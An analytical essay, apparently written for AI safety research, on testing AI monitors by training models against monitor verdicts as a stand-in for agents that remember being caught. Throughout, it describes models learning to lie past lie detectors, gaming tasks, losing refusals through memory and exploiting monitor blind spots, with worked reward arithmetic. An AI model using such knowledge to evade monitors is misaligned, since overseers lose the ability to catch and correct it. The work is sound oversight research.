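# Training AI models against monitors as a substitute for memory of past attempts

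## Episodes, memory and monitors

A monitor is a system that reads what an AI model does, writes or computes and flags misbehaviour. Developers use monitors because they cannot yet guarantee that a capable model will behave well unwatched. They usually test a monitor by having a model attempt something forbidden in a simulated task and counting how often the monitor flags it. In most of these tests, the model starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. Many AI agents now on sale, however, keep notes on earlier work and read them later. Such an agent could in principle keep a record of which attempts a monitor stopped. To estimate how well a monitor would work against such an agent, researchers can train a model on the monitor's verdicts, so that the changes to the model's weights substitute for the notes.

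### Episodes and stateless models

An episode is one task or conversation from start to finish. For example, a user asks an agent (a language model connected to tools such as a browser or a command line) to fix a bug, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and reports back. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes this as the usual way to build, deploy and evaluate language-model agents. When the episode ends, the agent resets and loses whatever it found out, including which tool outputs it trusted and which approaches it abandoned.

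Language models forget past interactions without being programmed to. A model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, don't change during ordinary use. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call such models stateless because they store no record of prompts and outputs between interactions. A long chat feels continuous because the chat software puts the earlier messages back into the input with each new one. Perrier and Bennett stress that the model itself stays stateless even then. It has only the version of the earlier messages that appears in the prompt, which may have been shortened or rewritten.

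In a monitoring test, a stateless model is one that carries no record from one episode to the next. If the same model is given a notebook that persists between episodes, it has cross-episode memory, even though the network itself retains no more than before.

Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different runs. We can think of a model as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. We write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. If the model is stateless, s contains only the current episode, so the hundredth attempt at a task comes from the same probabilities as the first. Memory can add a record of earlier attempts to s, so the probabilities can change from one attempt to the next.

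Statelessness makes safety testing much easier. As Ding and colleagues explain, if an agent resets after each episode, a designer can judge it almost entirely one episode at a time, without considering its history. It is enough to check that nothing harmful has got into the prompt and that the agent has permission for the tools it is using.

### Two places to keep experience

Experience can outlast an episode either in the weights or in an external memory.

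Past attempts affect a model's weights only through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more probable. If a model writes eight programs for the same exercise and two pass the tests, the adjustment makes programs like those two slightly more likely. These small shifts add up over thousands of exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits this kind of training with teaching the company's models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the reward depends only on the final result, training doesn't directly grade how the model reached it. But a developer can also reward or penalise other things. If the developer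 subtracts points whenever a monitor flags an attempt, the monitor's verdicts start to shape the weights too. This training changes the model's tendencies but doesn't give it a record of what it tried.

An external memory does not change the model's weights. Software saves text during or after an episode, in files or a database, and adds some of it to the input of a later episode. In their survey, Ding and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks, and they list the ability to adapt without retraining as one of the attractions of such agents. They also include task lists, permissions, stored credentials and audit trails in the saved material, all of which can affect what the agent does next.

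### What a monitor reads

Most obviously, a monitor can read the model's actions, including the commands it runs, the messages it sends, the files it changes and the answer it gives. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this chain of thought. A monitor can also use the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes between input and output, which people cannot read unaided.

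Korbak and colleagues argue that the chain of thought is worth monitoring. They say that current models have to use it as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can understand it by default. In experiments, models that misbehave have often stated their plans in their reasoning. When a monitor flags such a passage, the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer action, or send it for closer review. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some misbehaviour gets through.

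Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from what it can observe. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), it requires that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in the chain of thought in a form the monitor can read. The paper's example is a model that plans to lie to a user to get root access, meaning full control of the user's computer. A monitor should easily catch this plan if the model states it clearly in its chain of thought, but it has far less evidence if the reasoning is illegible or never written down.

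Monitors seem to do much worse when they see only a model's actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found this by comparing monitors that saw only actions, only the chain of thought, or all messages from small models that pass text through the same layers several times. In some examples, the model's final answer had become too short to mention how a cue in the prompt bore on it, while the reasoning still spelled out the connection. The researchers picked those examples as illustrations, so they suggest a mechanism but don't show how common it is. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves that practical chain-of-thought monitors can outperform practical monitors of the output alone, but not that they always do.

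### Error rates and trust

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of real misbehaviour that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent behaviour that it flags. Because misbehaviour is usually rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alerts false. For example, if an agent performs 100,000 actions, 10 of them bad, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 9 of the bad actions and about 1,000 of the good ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of an alert. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if having the model try again takes few resources.

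OpenAI's tests of a monitor called Auto-review show how a developer can estimate a monitor's true and false positive rates. Auto-review is a separate model that checks certain commands before an agent runs them outside its sandbox, the walled-off space where it normally works. To estimate the true positive rate, OpenAI edited records of its employees' agents at work so that an action became forbidden, for instance by deleting the user's permission for it. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories and counted how many Auto-review rejected. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests and measured how often Auto-review refused them, which approximates the false positive rate provided nearly all the requests were legitimate.

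All of these cases are recordings. The monitor passes judgement on them, and there is no live agent to respond to the judgement.

The monitor is often a language model too, so testers have to decide which models to rely on. They treat an "untrusted" model as possibly working against its operators. They assume that a "trusted" monitor is not, usually because it is a weaker model and so less able to plan and conceal such behavior. Both labels are assumptions that testers adopt as a precaution. A company can believe that its newest model is well behaved and still treat it as untrusted in a test, to find out what would happen if that belief were wrong. A trusted monitor is also not necessarily accurate. Korbak and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly prompted less capable models to serve as monitors, which leaves a weaker model checking the work of a stronger one.

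### Agents that remember

Products with memory have spread quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT first got a memory in April 2024, when it began saving facts, typically at a user's request. A year later OpenAI added a background process that writes notes from past chats without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a rebuilt version of that process for 2026, refers to hundreds of millions of users and time horizons of several years.

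Personal agents go further, because they act on what they remember. Meta released one called Muse in September 2026. It can book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, and according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) it can act on details the person mentioned only once. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports, based on Muse's internal instructions, that Muse updates its files on users and their contacts every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night. Users can read the files. Meta did not dispute the findings. TIME put the number of users at 4 million by early October.

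Those instructions tell Muse agents to pass on lessons to one another, with names and other identifying details removed. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not share them directly between users' machines. Either way, what one agent learns can reach other agents, which matters for monitoring.

OpenAI introduced its personal agents, Dots, on 29 September. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, they run on GPT-6 Astra, learn from users' feedback and carry context between channels, so a project can start in ChatGPT and continue in Slack. The same article lists competitors from Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Instinct. OpenAI has since begun opening Dots to everyone on its $20-a-month plan. Users can ask a Dot not to use a piece of information, but Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* notes that they cannot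 delete individual memories. To clear what a Dot has retained, they have to delete the Dot.

Safety researchers have noticed the mismatch between these products and the usual tests. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that tests of single exchanges miss risks that build up across sessions, and that developers should assess whole histories of interaction instead. Their perspective paper reports no new measurements, and they acknowledge that existing studies do not establish how common memory failures are in deployed systems. Ding and colleagues argue more bluntly that the single-episode safety argument no longer holds once stored records can shape or authorise an agent's next action. Both papers mainly address memories that are out of date, leak private information, or were planted by an attacker, which are different problems from an agent accurately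 remembering its own dealings with a monitor.

The ingredients for this already exist. Muse shares its machine with a separate agent called Sentinel, which has to approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. Auto-review, which OpenAI has adapted for Dots, blocks commands it judges unsafe and sends the agent a message with the verdict and an instruction to avoid similar actions. A stateless agent loses that message when the episode ends, but an agent with memory might keep it. Keeping it helps if the agent is well-intentioned, because it will not try the same forbidden action again, but it also gives an untrusted model information about what the monitor catches.

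OpenAI checked whether the "persistent" setting of Dots weakens its monitors and found results broadly similar to those for the same model without it. But persistence in that test meant a budget of 30 minutes of simulated time, not a record of earlier catches. If a tester measures a true positive rate of 90% on a stateless model, that estimate applies to every later attempt at the same tasks, because the policy doesn't change between attempts. If the model has memory, the estimate describes the first attempt, when the record is still empty, and may not hold for later ones. It therefore remains an open question whether a monitor tested on stateless models would still work on a model that remembers being caught.

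## The argument for training as a substitute for memory

The most direct way to test how a monitor would perform against a model with memory is to give the model memory. With the training substitute, a developer instead rewards the model according to the monitor's verdicts over many attempts, then measures the monitor again on the trained model, which still has no memory of past attempts.

A graded attempt is one whose outcome, caught or not caught, reaches the learner. The case for letting graded attempts in the weights stand in for graded attempts in a notebook has four premises:

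1. What a model gains from remembering is chiefly knowledge of which attempts the monitor caught.
2. Training on the monitor's verdicts gives the model that knowledge.
3. A model trained on the verdicts behaves as it would if it remembered them.
4. Deployment gives the model no better chance to learn about the monitor than training did.

If all four conditions hold, a monitor that still catches the trained model would also catch a model that remembers its past attempts. None of the conditions follows from the others. For instance, a model might learn from every verdict in training and still act differently from a model that reads the same verdicts in a file.

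### An upper bound or a prediction

Suppose training against the monitor lowers its true positive rate from 90% to 70%. If a developer treats this drop as an upper bound on how much memory of past attempts could help the model evade the monitor, they conclude that the monitor would catch at least 70% of misbehaviour by a model with memory. This assumes that training helps the model at least as much as memory would. If they instead treat the drop as a prediction of memory's effect, they conclude that the monitor would catch about 70%, which assumes that training and memory help about equally.

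Too little training therefore makes the result wrong both as a bound and as an estimate, while too much makes it wrong only as an estimate. Suppose the true figure for a model with memory is 70%. With too little training, the developer might measure 85%, and both "at least 85%" and "about 85%" would overstate the monitor's performance. With too much, the developer might measure 40%. "At least 40%" would be true, though not very useful, but "about 40%" would be 30 points too low. The bound is also informative only when the monitor does well, because a monitor that fails against a heavily trained model might still work against one with a few pages of notes.

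*LoRA Without Regret*, an article on low-cost fine-tuning from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models takes in about one bit of information per episode. By this rough theoretical estimate, 50 graded attempts would supply around 50 bits, and fewer if the verdicts are easy to guess. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts, for example, 50 verdicts carry only about 23 bits. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used 150,000 episodes, 3,000 times as many, to train models on a lie detector's verdicts. That much training is suitable for estimating an upper bound on what an agent could learn from past attempts, but not for predicting what a deployed agent would learn, unless that agent would also collect verdicts on that scale.

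No setting on a training run corresponds to a given number of remembered attempts, such as 50. Counting episodes isn't enough either, because the outcome in Cundy and Gleave's experiments also depended on how freely the model explored during training and on the strength of the KL penalty, a training term that keeps the model's behaviour close to a reference model's.

### Why not just supply the memory?

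One reason to train a model rather than give it a memory of past attempts is that the tester can at least choose how many graded attempts it gets and how strongly each one counts. Memory software varies in what it saves, how it summarises it and what it fetches, so agents with identical histories can start a task with different information. Anyone who tests a monitor on an agent with memory is therefore testing the memory software too. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared several kinds of memory on simulated science tasks. Llama-4-Scout, an open-weight model, completed 9.4% of new tasks with no memory and 20.0% when it could retrieve records of earlier attempts, but only 7.2% when the memory also held rules that the model had inferred from those records. The same combination helped another model, Gemma-4-31B. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken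 rule can shape later attempts, whose records then lead the model to infer the same mistake again. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem: accuracy was 43.2% with a memory that the model kept rewriting, against 76.6% with the raw records.

Saving compute is a reason to train a model on past attempts, rather than give it a record of them, only when there are many attempts. Agents typically reread their notes at every step, and Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, found that giving one agent all 191 of its saved guidelines raised its token use by 78% per task. A very long record would add far more tokens. Cundy and Gleave capped answers at 103 tokens, but 150,000 of them could still fill about 15 million tokens. The compute for training on that experience is spent once, however often the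 agent is used afterwards. For 50 attempts, though, pasting the record into a prompt takes much less compute than a training run.

The third reason is that current models use long records unevenly. In the IBM study by Jayaram and colleagues, the relatively weak gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines and 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. The stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with all the guidelines. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, notes that models use information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long input. So if a monitor catches an agent that has a long record of past attempts, the tester can't tell whether the monitor is good or the agent overlooked a relevant entry that a later model might notice.

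This is a decent argument for training when the goal is an upper bound, but it counts against training when the goal is to predict how today's agents will behave, because that prediction should account for how poorly they use their own notes.

### Similar methods with other purposes

Developers also train on monitors' verdicts to improve models. Cundy and Gleave asked whether a lie detector could help produce honest models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) is about using monitors to reduce reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended. Such work aims to produce a better model, so less misbehaviour counts as success. The training substitute uses the trained model to test the monitor, and a model that stops misbehaving provides no test because it leaves the monitor nothing to catch.

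Cundy and Gleave's rewards show how easily this could happen. A lie that the detector missed earned 2, a truthful answer earned 1, and a lie that the detector caught earned −1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns 2 − 3*t* on average, which exceeds the reward for a truthful answer only when *t* is below one third. If the detector catches 90% of lies, the model earns −0.7. Unless the model can tell which lies the detector will miss, it does better to stop lying. A remembering agent might stop too, so the result would be real and even encouraging, but it would be evidence that the monitor deters misbehaviour, not that it detects it.

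Testers can also describe the monitor to the model in a prompt, which shows what the model does with facts someone else has worked out. The tester picks those facts and may include some that no series of attempts would reveal, such as the exact score at which the monitor raises an alert. Graded attempts supply only outcomes, and the learner has to work out what they have in common.

Training against a monitor more closely resembles fine-tuning to measure a hidden capability. Evaluators sometimes suspect that a model can do more than it shows when asked, so they train it, often on examples of good performance, to bring out the most it can do. They can use any training signal that achieves this, but training meant to predict the effect of memory can use only the verdicts that the agent would have seen. Training meant to give an upper bound on that effect is closer to capability testing, since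 it may overestimate the effect, but the bound is still a claim about what an agent could learn from experience with a monitor.

### Fifty attempts and a new monitor

Suppose a model has made 50 graded attempts against a monitor, and its developers make two copies, a notebook copy and a trained copy. They give the notebook copy a file listing every attempt and its verdict. They give the trained copy no file, but train its weights on the same 50 attempts. Then they replace the monitor with a different one.

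Even before the replacement, the copies differ in ways that matter for premise 1, that memory mainly provides knowledge of catches. A record of 50 attempts also shows which tools worked and where the files were. At IBM, 228 of the 290 lessons that DeepSeek-V3.2 drew from its own history came from successes and 62 from failures. That split mostly reflects how often the agent succeeded, but it does show what an ordinary agent's memory contains. Such lessons make an agent generally more competent, possibly including at what the monitor is meant to stop.

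Memory can change what an agent is willing to do, too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent save strategies from ordinary programming tasks for three rounds, without any monitor's verdicts. Its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In the same paper, models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves, so memory and training both have side effects, though not necessarily the same ones. Premise 1 is most plausible for an agent that has done little except try one forbidden task, and much less plausible for one that has done months of varied work.

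Premise 2, that training delivers the knowledge, seems doubtful with only 50 attempts. Cundy and Gleave used batches of 512 answers, so 50 would be about a tenth of one batch. Many training algorithms also score each attempt against the average of its group. If the monitor caught every attempt in a group, the scores would all be equal, and training on them wouldn't favor any attempt over another. The notebook copy could still read that every attempt so far had failed.

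It might also use that information to try something new. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024), models could see their earlier attempts and rewards while their weights stayed fixed. In 2% of runs, GPT-4o mini found a way of gaming a task that it never produced in 10,000 independent attempts. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally, so training on independent attempts can miss strategies that a model would find if it saw its earlier results.

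Even with many verdicts, what a model learns from them depends on the training algorithm. Cundy and Gleave gave two algorithms the same labelled answers. The first, which has the model generate new answers during training, produced models that deceived in over 85% of their answers when detectors were less accurate. The second learns from a fixed set of answers, and its rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. A tester who picks the second algorithm could easily underestimate what a model that remembers past attempts would do.

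Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to state the problem exactly. They measure what a model gains from data, whether it reads the data as context or absorbs them by fine-tuning, as the number of bits saved when it predicts new outcomes. On average, for either store,

gain = *G* − storage loss − decoding loss,

where *G* is the most that the data could contribute. Storage loss is relevant information that the store drops, and decoding loss is the amount by which the model's predictions fall short of the best that the store would allow. Our two copies have the same 50 attempts and so the same *G*. Which copy gains more depends entirely on the losses, and nothing guarantees that the weights lose less. A tester who wants an upper bound has to give the trained copy more attempts, which raises its *G*. The formula concerns prediction, however, and a model that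 can predict a monitor's verdicts will not necessarily act on them.

The new monitor casts the most doubt on premise 3, that the two copies behave alike. In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues trained small models to find objects in mazes. Each maze held 20 objects. In training, 15 served as goals, and the agent only walked past the other five. Agents that relied on their weights were much worse at reaching those five. They improved when the researchers also gave them records of relevant earlier episodes, but still fell well short of their performance on the trained goals. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found the same general pattern, with some exceptions, in large pretrained models given matched data.

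By analogy, the trained copy has habits that suit the old monitor, while the notebook copy can reread the same 50 attempts to answer a different question, such as which of the catches any monitor would have made. The analogy is limited because Lampinen and colleagues always included a relevant record among those they supplied, whereas a real agent has to find the right page itself.

The model also has to notice when a memory is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later event implicitly invalidates an earlier memory, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. In the simpler scenarios, it got 92% right on questions about whether the old fact still held, but only 30% on questions that assumed it did. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that reliance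 on outdated memories varies with a model's size. Better memory software can help a great deal. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test with more direct updates, a model using a memory system that edited its own entries answered 98% of questions correctly, but 81% when new facts arrived under shortened names that made the old entries harder to find.

If the notebook copy gets no information about the replacement, it may keep planning around the old monitor and do no better than the trained copy. If it gets that information, it may do considerably better. The trained copy's result doesn't reliably predict the notebook copy's result in either case, and in the second it isn't an upper bound. Training against a variety of monitors might help, but more training against the old one would only fit the model's habits more closely to it.

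Premise 4, that deployment offers no better chance to learn, starts to matter at the 51st attempt. If the notebook copy still receives verdicts, it can start taking notes on the new monitor immediately, while the trained copy won't change until someone trains it again. The gap between them could widen quickly if agents pool their lessons, as Muse's instructions direct, but it could stay small if deployed agents rarely learn whether a monitor flagged them. To defend an upper bound, the tester has to estimate how many verdicts a deployed agent could collect, and from which monitors, before deciding how long to train.

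## What a model learns from being caught, in its weights or in its memory

Under premise 1, a model benefits from remembering past attempts mainly by learning what the monitor catches, and under premise 2, training teaches it the same thing. The value of this knowledge depends on how good the monitor is and how many ways the model can misbehave.

### What it is worth to know a monitor's misses

Cundy and Gleave gave the model a reward of 1 for telling the truth, 2 for an uncaught lie and −1 for a caught one. If the model can't tell in advance which of its lies the detector will catch, it earns 2 − 3*t* on average by lying, where *t* is the detector's true positive rate. This is more than it earns by telling the truth only when *t* is below one third.

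A model that knows which lies the detector misses earns 2 per answer if it can always find one, even against a detector that would catch 99% of its other possible lies. If each question allows only one lie, and the model knows whether the detector would catch it, the model lies only on the share 1 − *t* of questions where it would escape detection, and averages 2 − *t*. At *t* = 0.9 that is 1.1, compared with 1 for never lying. Knowing what the detector misses therefore adds only 0.1 per answer when there is one possible lie per question, but adds 1 when the model has plenty to choose from. A monitoring test that leaves the model only one way to misbehave will probably understate how much memory helps an agent with many.

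The knowledge doesn't have to be exact either. The one-third threshold applies separately to any type of lie the model can recognise. If the detector catches 90% of lies overall but only 20% of one type, lies of that type still earn 1.4 on average.

These calculations leave out false alarms because, in the main experiments, false alarms didn't reduce the model's reward. A simulated careful labeller checked each flagged answer and gave truthful ones the usual reward of 1. Cundy and Gleave also ran a variant in which every flagged answer earned −1, even if it was truthful. If the detector flags a share *f* of truthful answers, a truthful answer then earns 1 − 2*f* on average, and the break-even point rises to *t* = (1 + 2*f*)/3, which is 40% for a false positive rate of 10%. Cundy and Gleave note that false alarms in this variant also give the model extra information about the detector.

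All of this idealises Cundy and Gleave's setup. They turned the rewards of 2, 1 and −1 into noisy preferences between pairs of answers, so that an uncaught lie beat the truth in only about 73% of pairs. They then trained a second network, a reward model, on those preferences, and the model in training received only the reward model's scores. (In one variant, the reward model learned from the exact rewards instead.) There is no reason to expect a real training run to switch from lying to honesty at a true positive rate of exactly one third, and many of their models still lied when the rate was far higher.

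### How a verdict reaches the weights

Cundy and Gleave state the quantity that training tries to maximise as

*J* = *R* − β × KL.

*R* is the reward, KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. If training maximized *J*, each answer's probability would be proportional to its probability under the reference model times *e*^(*R*/β). At the default β of 0.1, one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by *e*^10, about 22,000.

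Suppose the reference model tells one uncaught lie for every 1,000 truthful answers. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies that ratio by about 22,000, so it tells about 22 uncaught lies for every truthful answer. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is only about 148, and the best policy tells roughly one uncaught lie for every seven truthful answers. Doubling β therefore changes the best policy from mostly lying to mostly honest. Real runs stop well short of the best policy, but the example shows why a tester needs to consider the choice of β.

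The penalty also has no counterpart in an agent with a notebook, because that agent's weights never change. No setting of β therefore makes training resemble the agent's memory. Some recent training recipes drop the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), on training models to solve mathematics problems with tools, does so to encourage exploration. A tester who wants an upper bound has some reason to do the same.

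The algorithm that Cundy and Gleave used for training on newly generated answers is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares them only with one another. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the usual formula for an answer's advantage, which is how far it did better or worse than the rest of its group:

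advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much each update counts. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the KL penalty separately, so the advantages depend only on the rewards.

Cundy and Gleave generated eight answers per group. Suppose that five are truthful, the detector catches two lies, and one lie gets through. With rewards of 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a caught lie and 2 for an uncaught lie, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.99. Each truthful answer then has an advantage of +0.38, each caught lie −1.64, and the uncaught lie +1.39, so training reinforces the uncaught lie almost four times as strongly as any single truthful answer.

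The results change a great deal with the make-up of the group:

| Group of eight | Each truthful answer | Each caught lie | Each uncaught lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 truthful, 2 caught, 1 uncaught | +0.38 | −1.64 | +1.39 |
| 6 truthful, 2 caught | +0.58 | −1.73 | none |
| 7 truthful, 1 uncaught | −0.38 | none | +2.65 |
| 8 truthful | 0 | none | none |

If a group of eight sampled answers contains six truthful ones and two caught lies, training reinforces only the truthful ones. The detector may have a serious blind spot, but the update won't reflect it because the model didn't sample a lie that the detector misses. If the group instead contains seven truthful answers and one uncaught lie, training makes the truthful answers less likely because the lie scored higher. The same model and detector can produce either group by chance, so what the model learns depends on which answers it happens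 to sample.

Chance matters most when misbehaviour is already rare. If a model lies in 5% of its answers and the detector misses a tenth of those lies, one answer in 200 is an uncaught lie. About 4% of groups of eight answers will contain an uncaught lie, and about 31% will contain a caught one. The 150,000 episodes in Cundy and Gleave's runs make 18,750 groups, so over 700 would contain an uncaught lie if the lying rate held steady. But training on the caught lies lowers that rate from the start, and the model may stop lying before it has sampled many uncaught lies. An honest model at the end therefore doesn't show that the detector had no blind spots, and testers should at least report how many uncaught lies the model produced during training.

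### The limits of a yes-or-no verdict

Even a model that samples widely gets very little information from each verdict. If the monitor catches an attempt with probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. If one of them occurs only 2% of the time, it is about 0.14 bits. Fifty attempts against a monitor that catches 98% of them therefore supply about 7 bits, enough at best to single out one of 128 equally likely explanations of what the monitor reacts to.

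This limit applies equally to a notebook and to the weights, since both receive the same verdicts. It is also generous, because it counts only attempts at misbehaviour. Where false alarms carry no penalty, a truthful answer gives no information about which lies the detector misses. A training run of 10,000 episodes in which the model misbehaves 200 times provides 200 verdicts about the monitor's true positive rate.

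GRPO makes lopsided outcomes costlier still. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, studied training with yes-or-no rewards and found that the signal is strongest when about half the attempts in a group succeed. One of their measures is the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures, without which every advantage is zero:

1 − *p*^8 − (1 − *p*)^8.

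This comes to 99% at *p* = 0.5, 57% at 0.1 or 0.9, and 15% at 0.02. Against a monitor that catches 98% of attempts, a model that always misbehaves would learn nothing from 85% of its groups.

Their experiments involved fixing software bugs, without a monitor. When they trained Qwen3-14B in batches of 64 groups, an average of only about 26 groups per batch contained both successes and failures. They then let the model restart some attempts partway through an earlier success or failure, to bring the success rate closer to half. The number of mixed groups rose to about 37, and the model reached the ordinary run's best score after 170 steps instead of 300. The number of graded attempts is therefore a poor measure of how much a model could have learned from them. Rebalancing attempts this way might help a tester who wants an upper bound, but it would make a prediction less accurate, because no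 deployed agent has its attempts rebalanced.

Training against a monitor gives a model little information, and the weights have ample room to store it. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which amounts to 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. They found that training an add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers worked as well as training the whole model, which has billions. If a model doesn't learn about a monitor from training, lack of storage is probably not the reason.

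A low bit count can still produce a large change in behaviour, though. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works far better than these numbers suggest. It argues that every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of the information in ordinary text prediction concerns something else. As evidence, it notes that further training a model to predict its own successful attempts, token by token, supplies many more bits but usually works less well.

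The essay's argument that reinforcement learning can make large changes with few bits holds only if the model is already close to the behaviour that earns the reward. Reinforcement learning can sharpen an existing skill but can't teach a language from scratch. By the same reasoning, a monitor's verdicts could quickly shift a model towards one of several things it already does, if it already represents the differences between them. They would do much less for a model that had to work out something new about the monitor. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for simple regularities in the verdicts than for complicated ones.

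### Outcomes without reasons

A verdict also doesn't show why the monitor flagged an episode. Suppose an agent opens a payroll file, runs a script and emails the output, and the monitor flags the episode. The cause could be any one of the three actions, or only their combination. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote in the episode, including the harmless ones. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that in mathematical reasoning, entirely different errors can receive the same number, so the number gives no direction on where or why an attempt went wrong.

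Repetition partly solves this problem for the weights. Harmless actions occur in both caught and uncaught episodes, so their effects on the weights tend to cancel out over thousands of attempts, though many won't over only 50.

An agent with a notebook has the same problem and handles it differently: it guesses. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe why the lessons that agents write for themselves are often wrong. The agent has a record of many actions and one label, success or failure, and has to infer which actions mattered and under what conditions. They collected 355 cases in which an agent failed with memory at a task that it had solved three times out of three without it. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the remembered item was simply wrong. In 41 it was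 valid but didn't apply, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better one. (The judge found no link to memory in the other 171, and agents do fail at random on tasks they can usually do.)

One of the wrong lessons, from a simulated household, was that a task with a lamp was finished once the object stood beside the lit lamp. The record of the episode that produced this lesson contradicted it, but the agent had only the lesson. An agent could just as easily write down a false rule about a monitor, then get caught repeatedly by following it or avoid harmless actions.

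So far this favours neither route, because the information is missing from the verdict itself. But training can use more than bare verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method for environments that return text, such as an error message from a failed program. The model reads its attempt together with the feedback and works out which words it would now consider more or less likely. Training then moves the model towards those revised probabilities even without the feedback in front of it, so the text affects the weights without being stored in them.

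Raw feedback isn't always enough for this. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method made a model worse when it had only one attempt per problem and no successful attempts to compare. When the model first explained each failure in writing and kept a running list of lessons, it did better than the original method did with eight attempts. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a second network to comment on each step of an attempt, then let the first model retry from before its mistake with the comments in view. The model made progress on problems where every ordinary attempt had failed and GRPO had nothing to learn from.

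When training substitutes for memory, the feedback in training should match the feedback in deployment. Auto-review, the OpenAI monitor described earlier, sends the agent a message when it refuses an action. If a monitor's messages include reasons, an agent with memory can save them word for word. A developer who trains a copy only on whether each action was allowed leaves out part of what the remembering agent would know, so the result isn't an upper bound, even after a very large number of attempts.

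### How an external memory works

Agents with an external memory follow much the same cycle whatever they are remembering. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, set it out formally:

1. The agent finishes a task, which leaves a record τ of what it did and some feedback *r*.
2. Software, usually with the help of a language model, condenses τ and *r* into a unit of experience *E*.
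3. It adds *E* to the memory *M* = {*E*₁, *E*₂, …, *E*ₙ}.
4. When a new task *x* arrives, the software retrieves a relevant part of the memory, *M*(*x*).
5. The model answers with both in its input: *y* = π([*x*; *M*(*x*)]).

The square brackets mean that the retrieved text and the task go into the prompt together. The policy π does not change, so all the learning is in *M*. Zhao and colleagues distinguish offline memory, which developers build in advance and then freeze, from online memory, which keeps growing during use. A frozen file of 50 attempts is offline memory, while an agent that keeps recording verdicts has online memory. A test of that agent with a frozen file describes it at only one moment.

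In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) write *r*ₐ(*x*, ℓ) for the text that a memory system *a* retrieves for input *x* after ℓ earlier interactions, and compare every result with a baseline that retrieves nothing. When this notation is applied to monitoring, a stateless test measures the true positive rate at ℓ = 0. How that rate changes as ℓ grows is an open question, and the curve will be different for each memory system.

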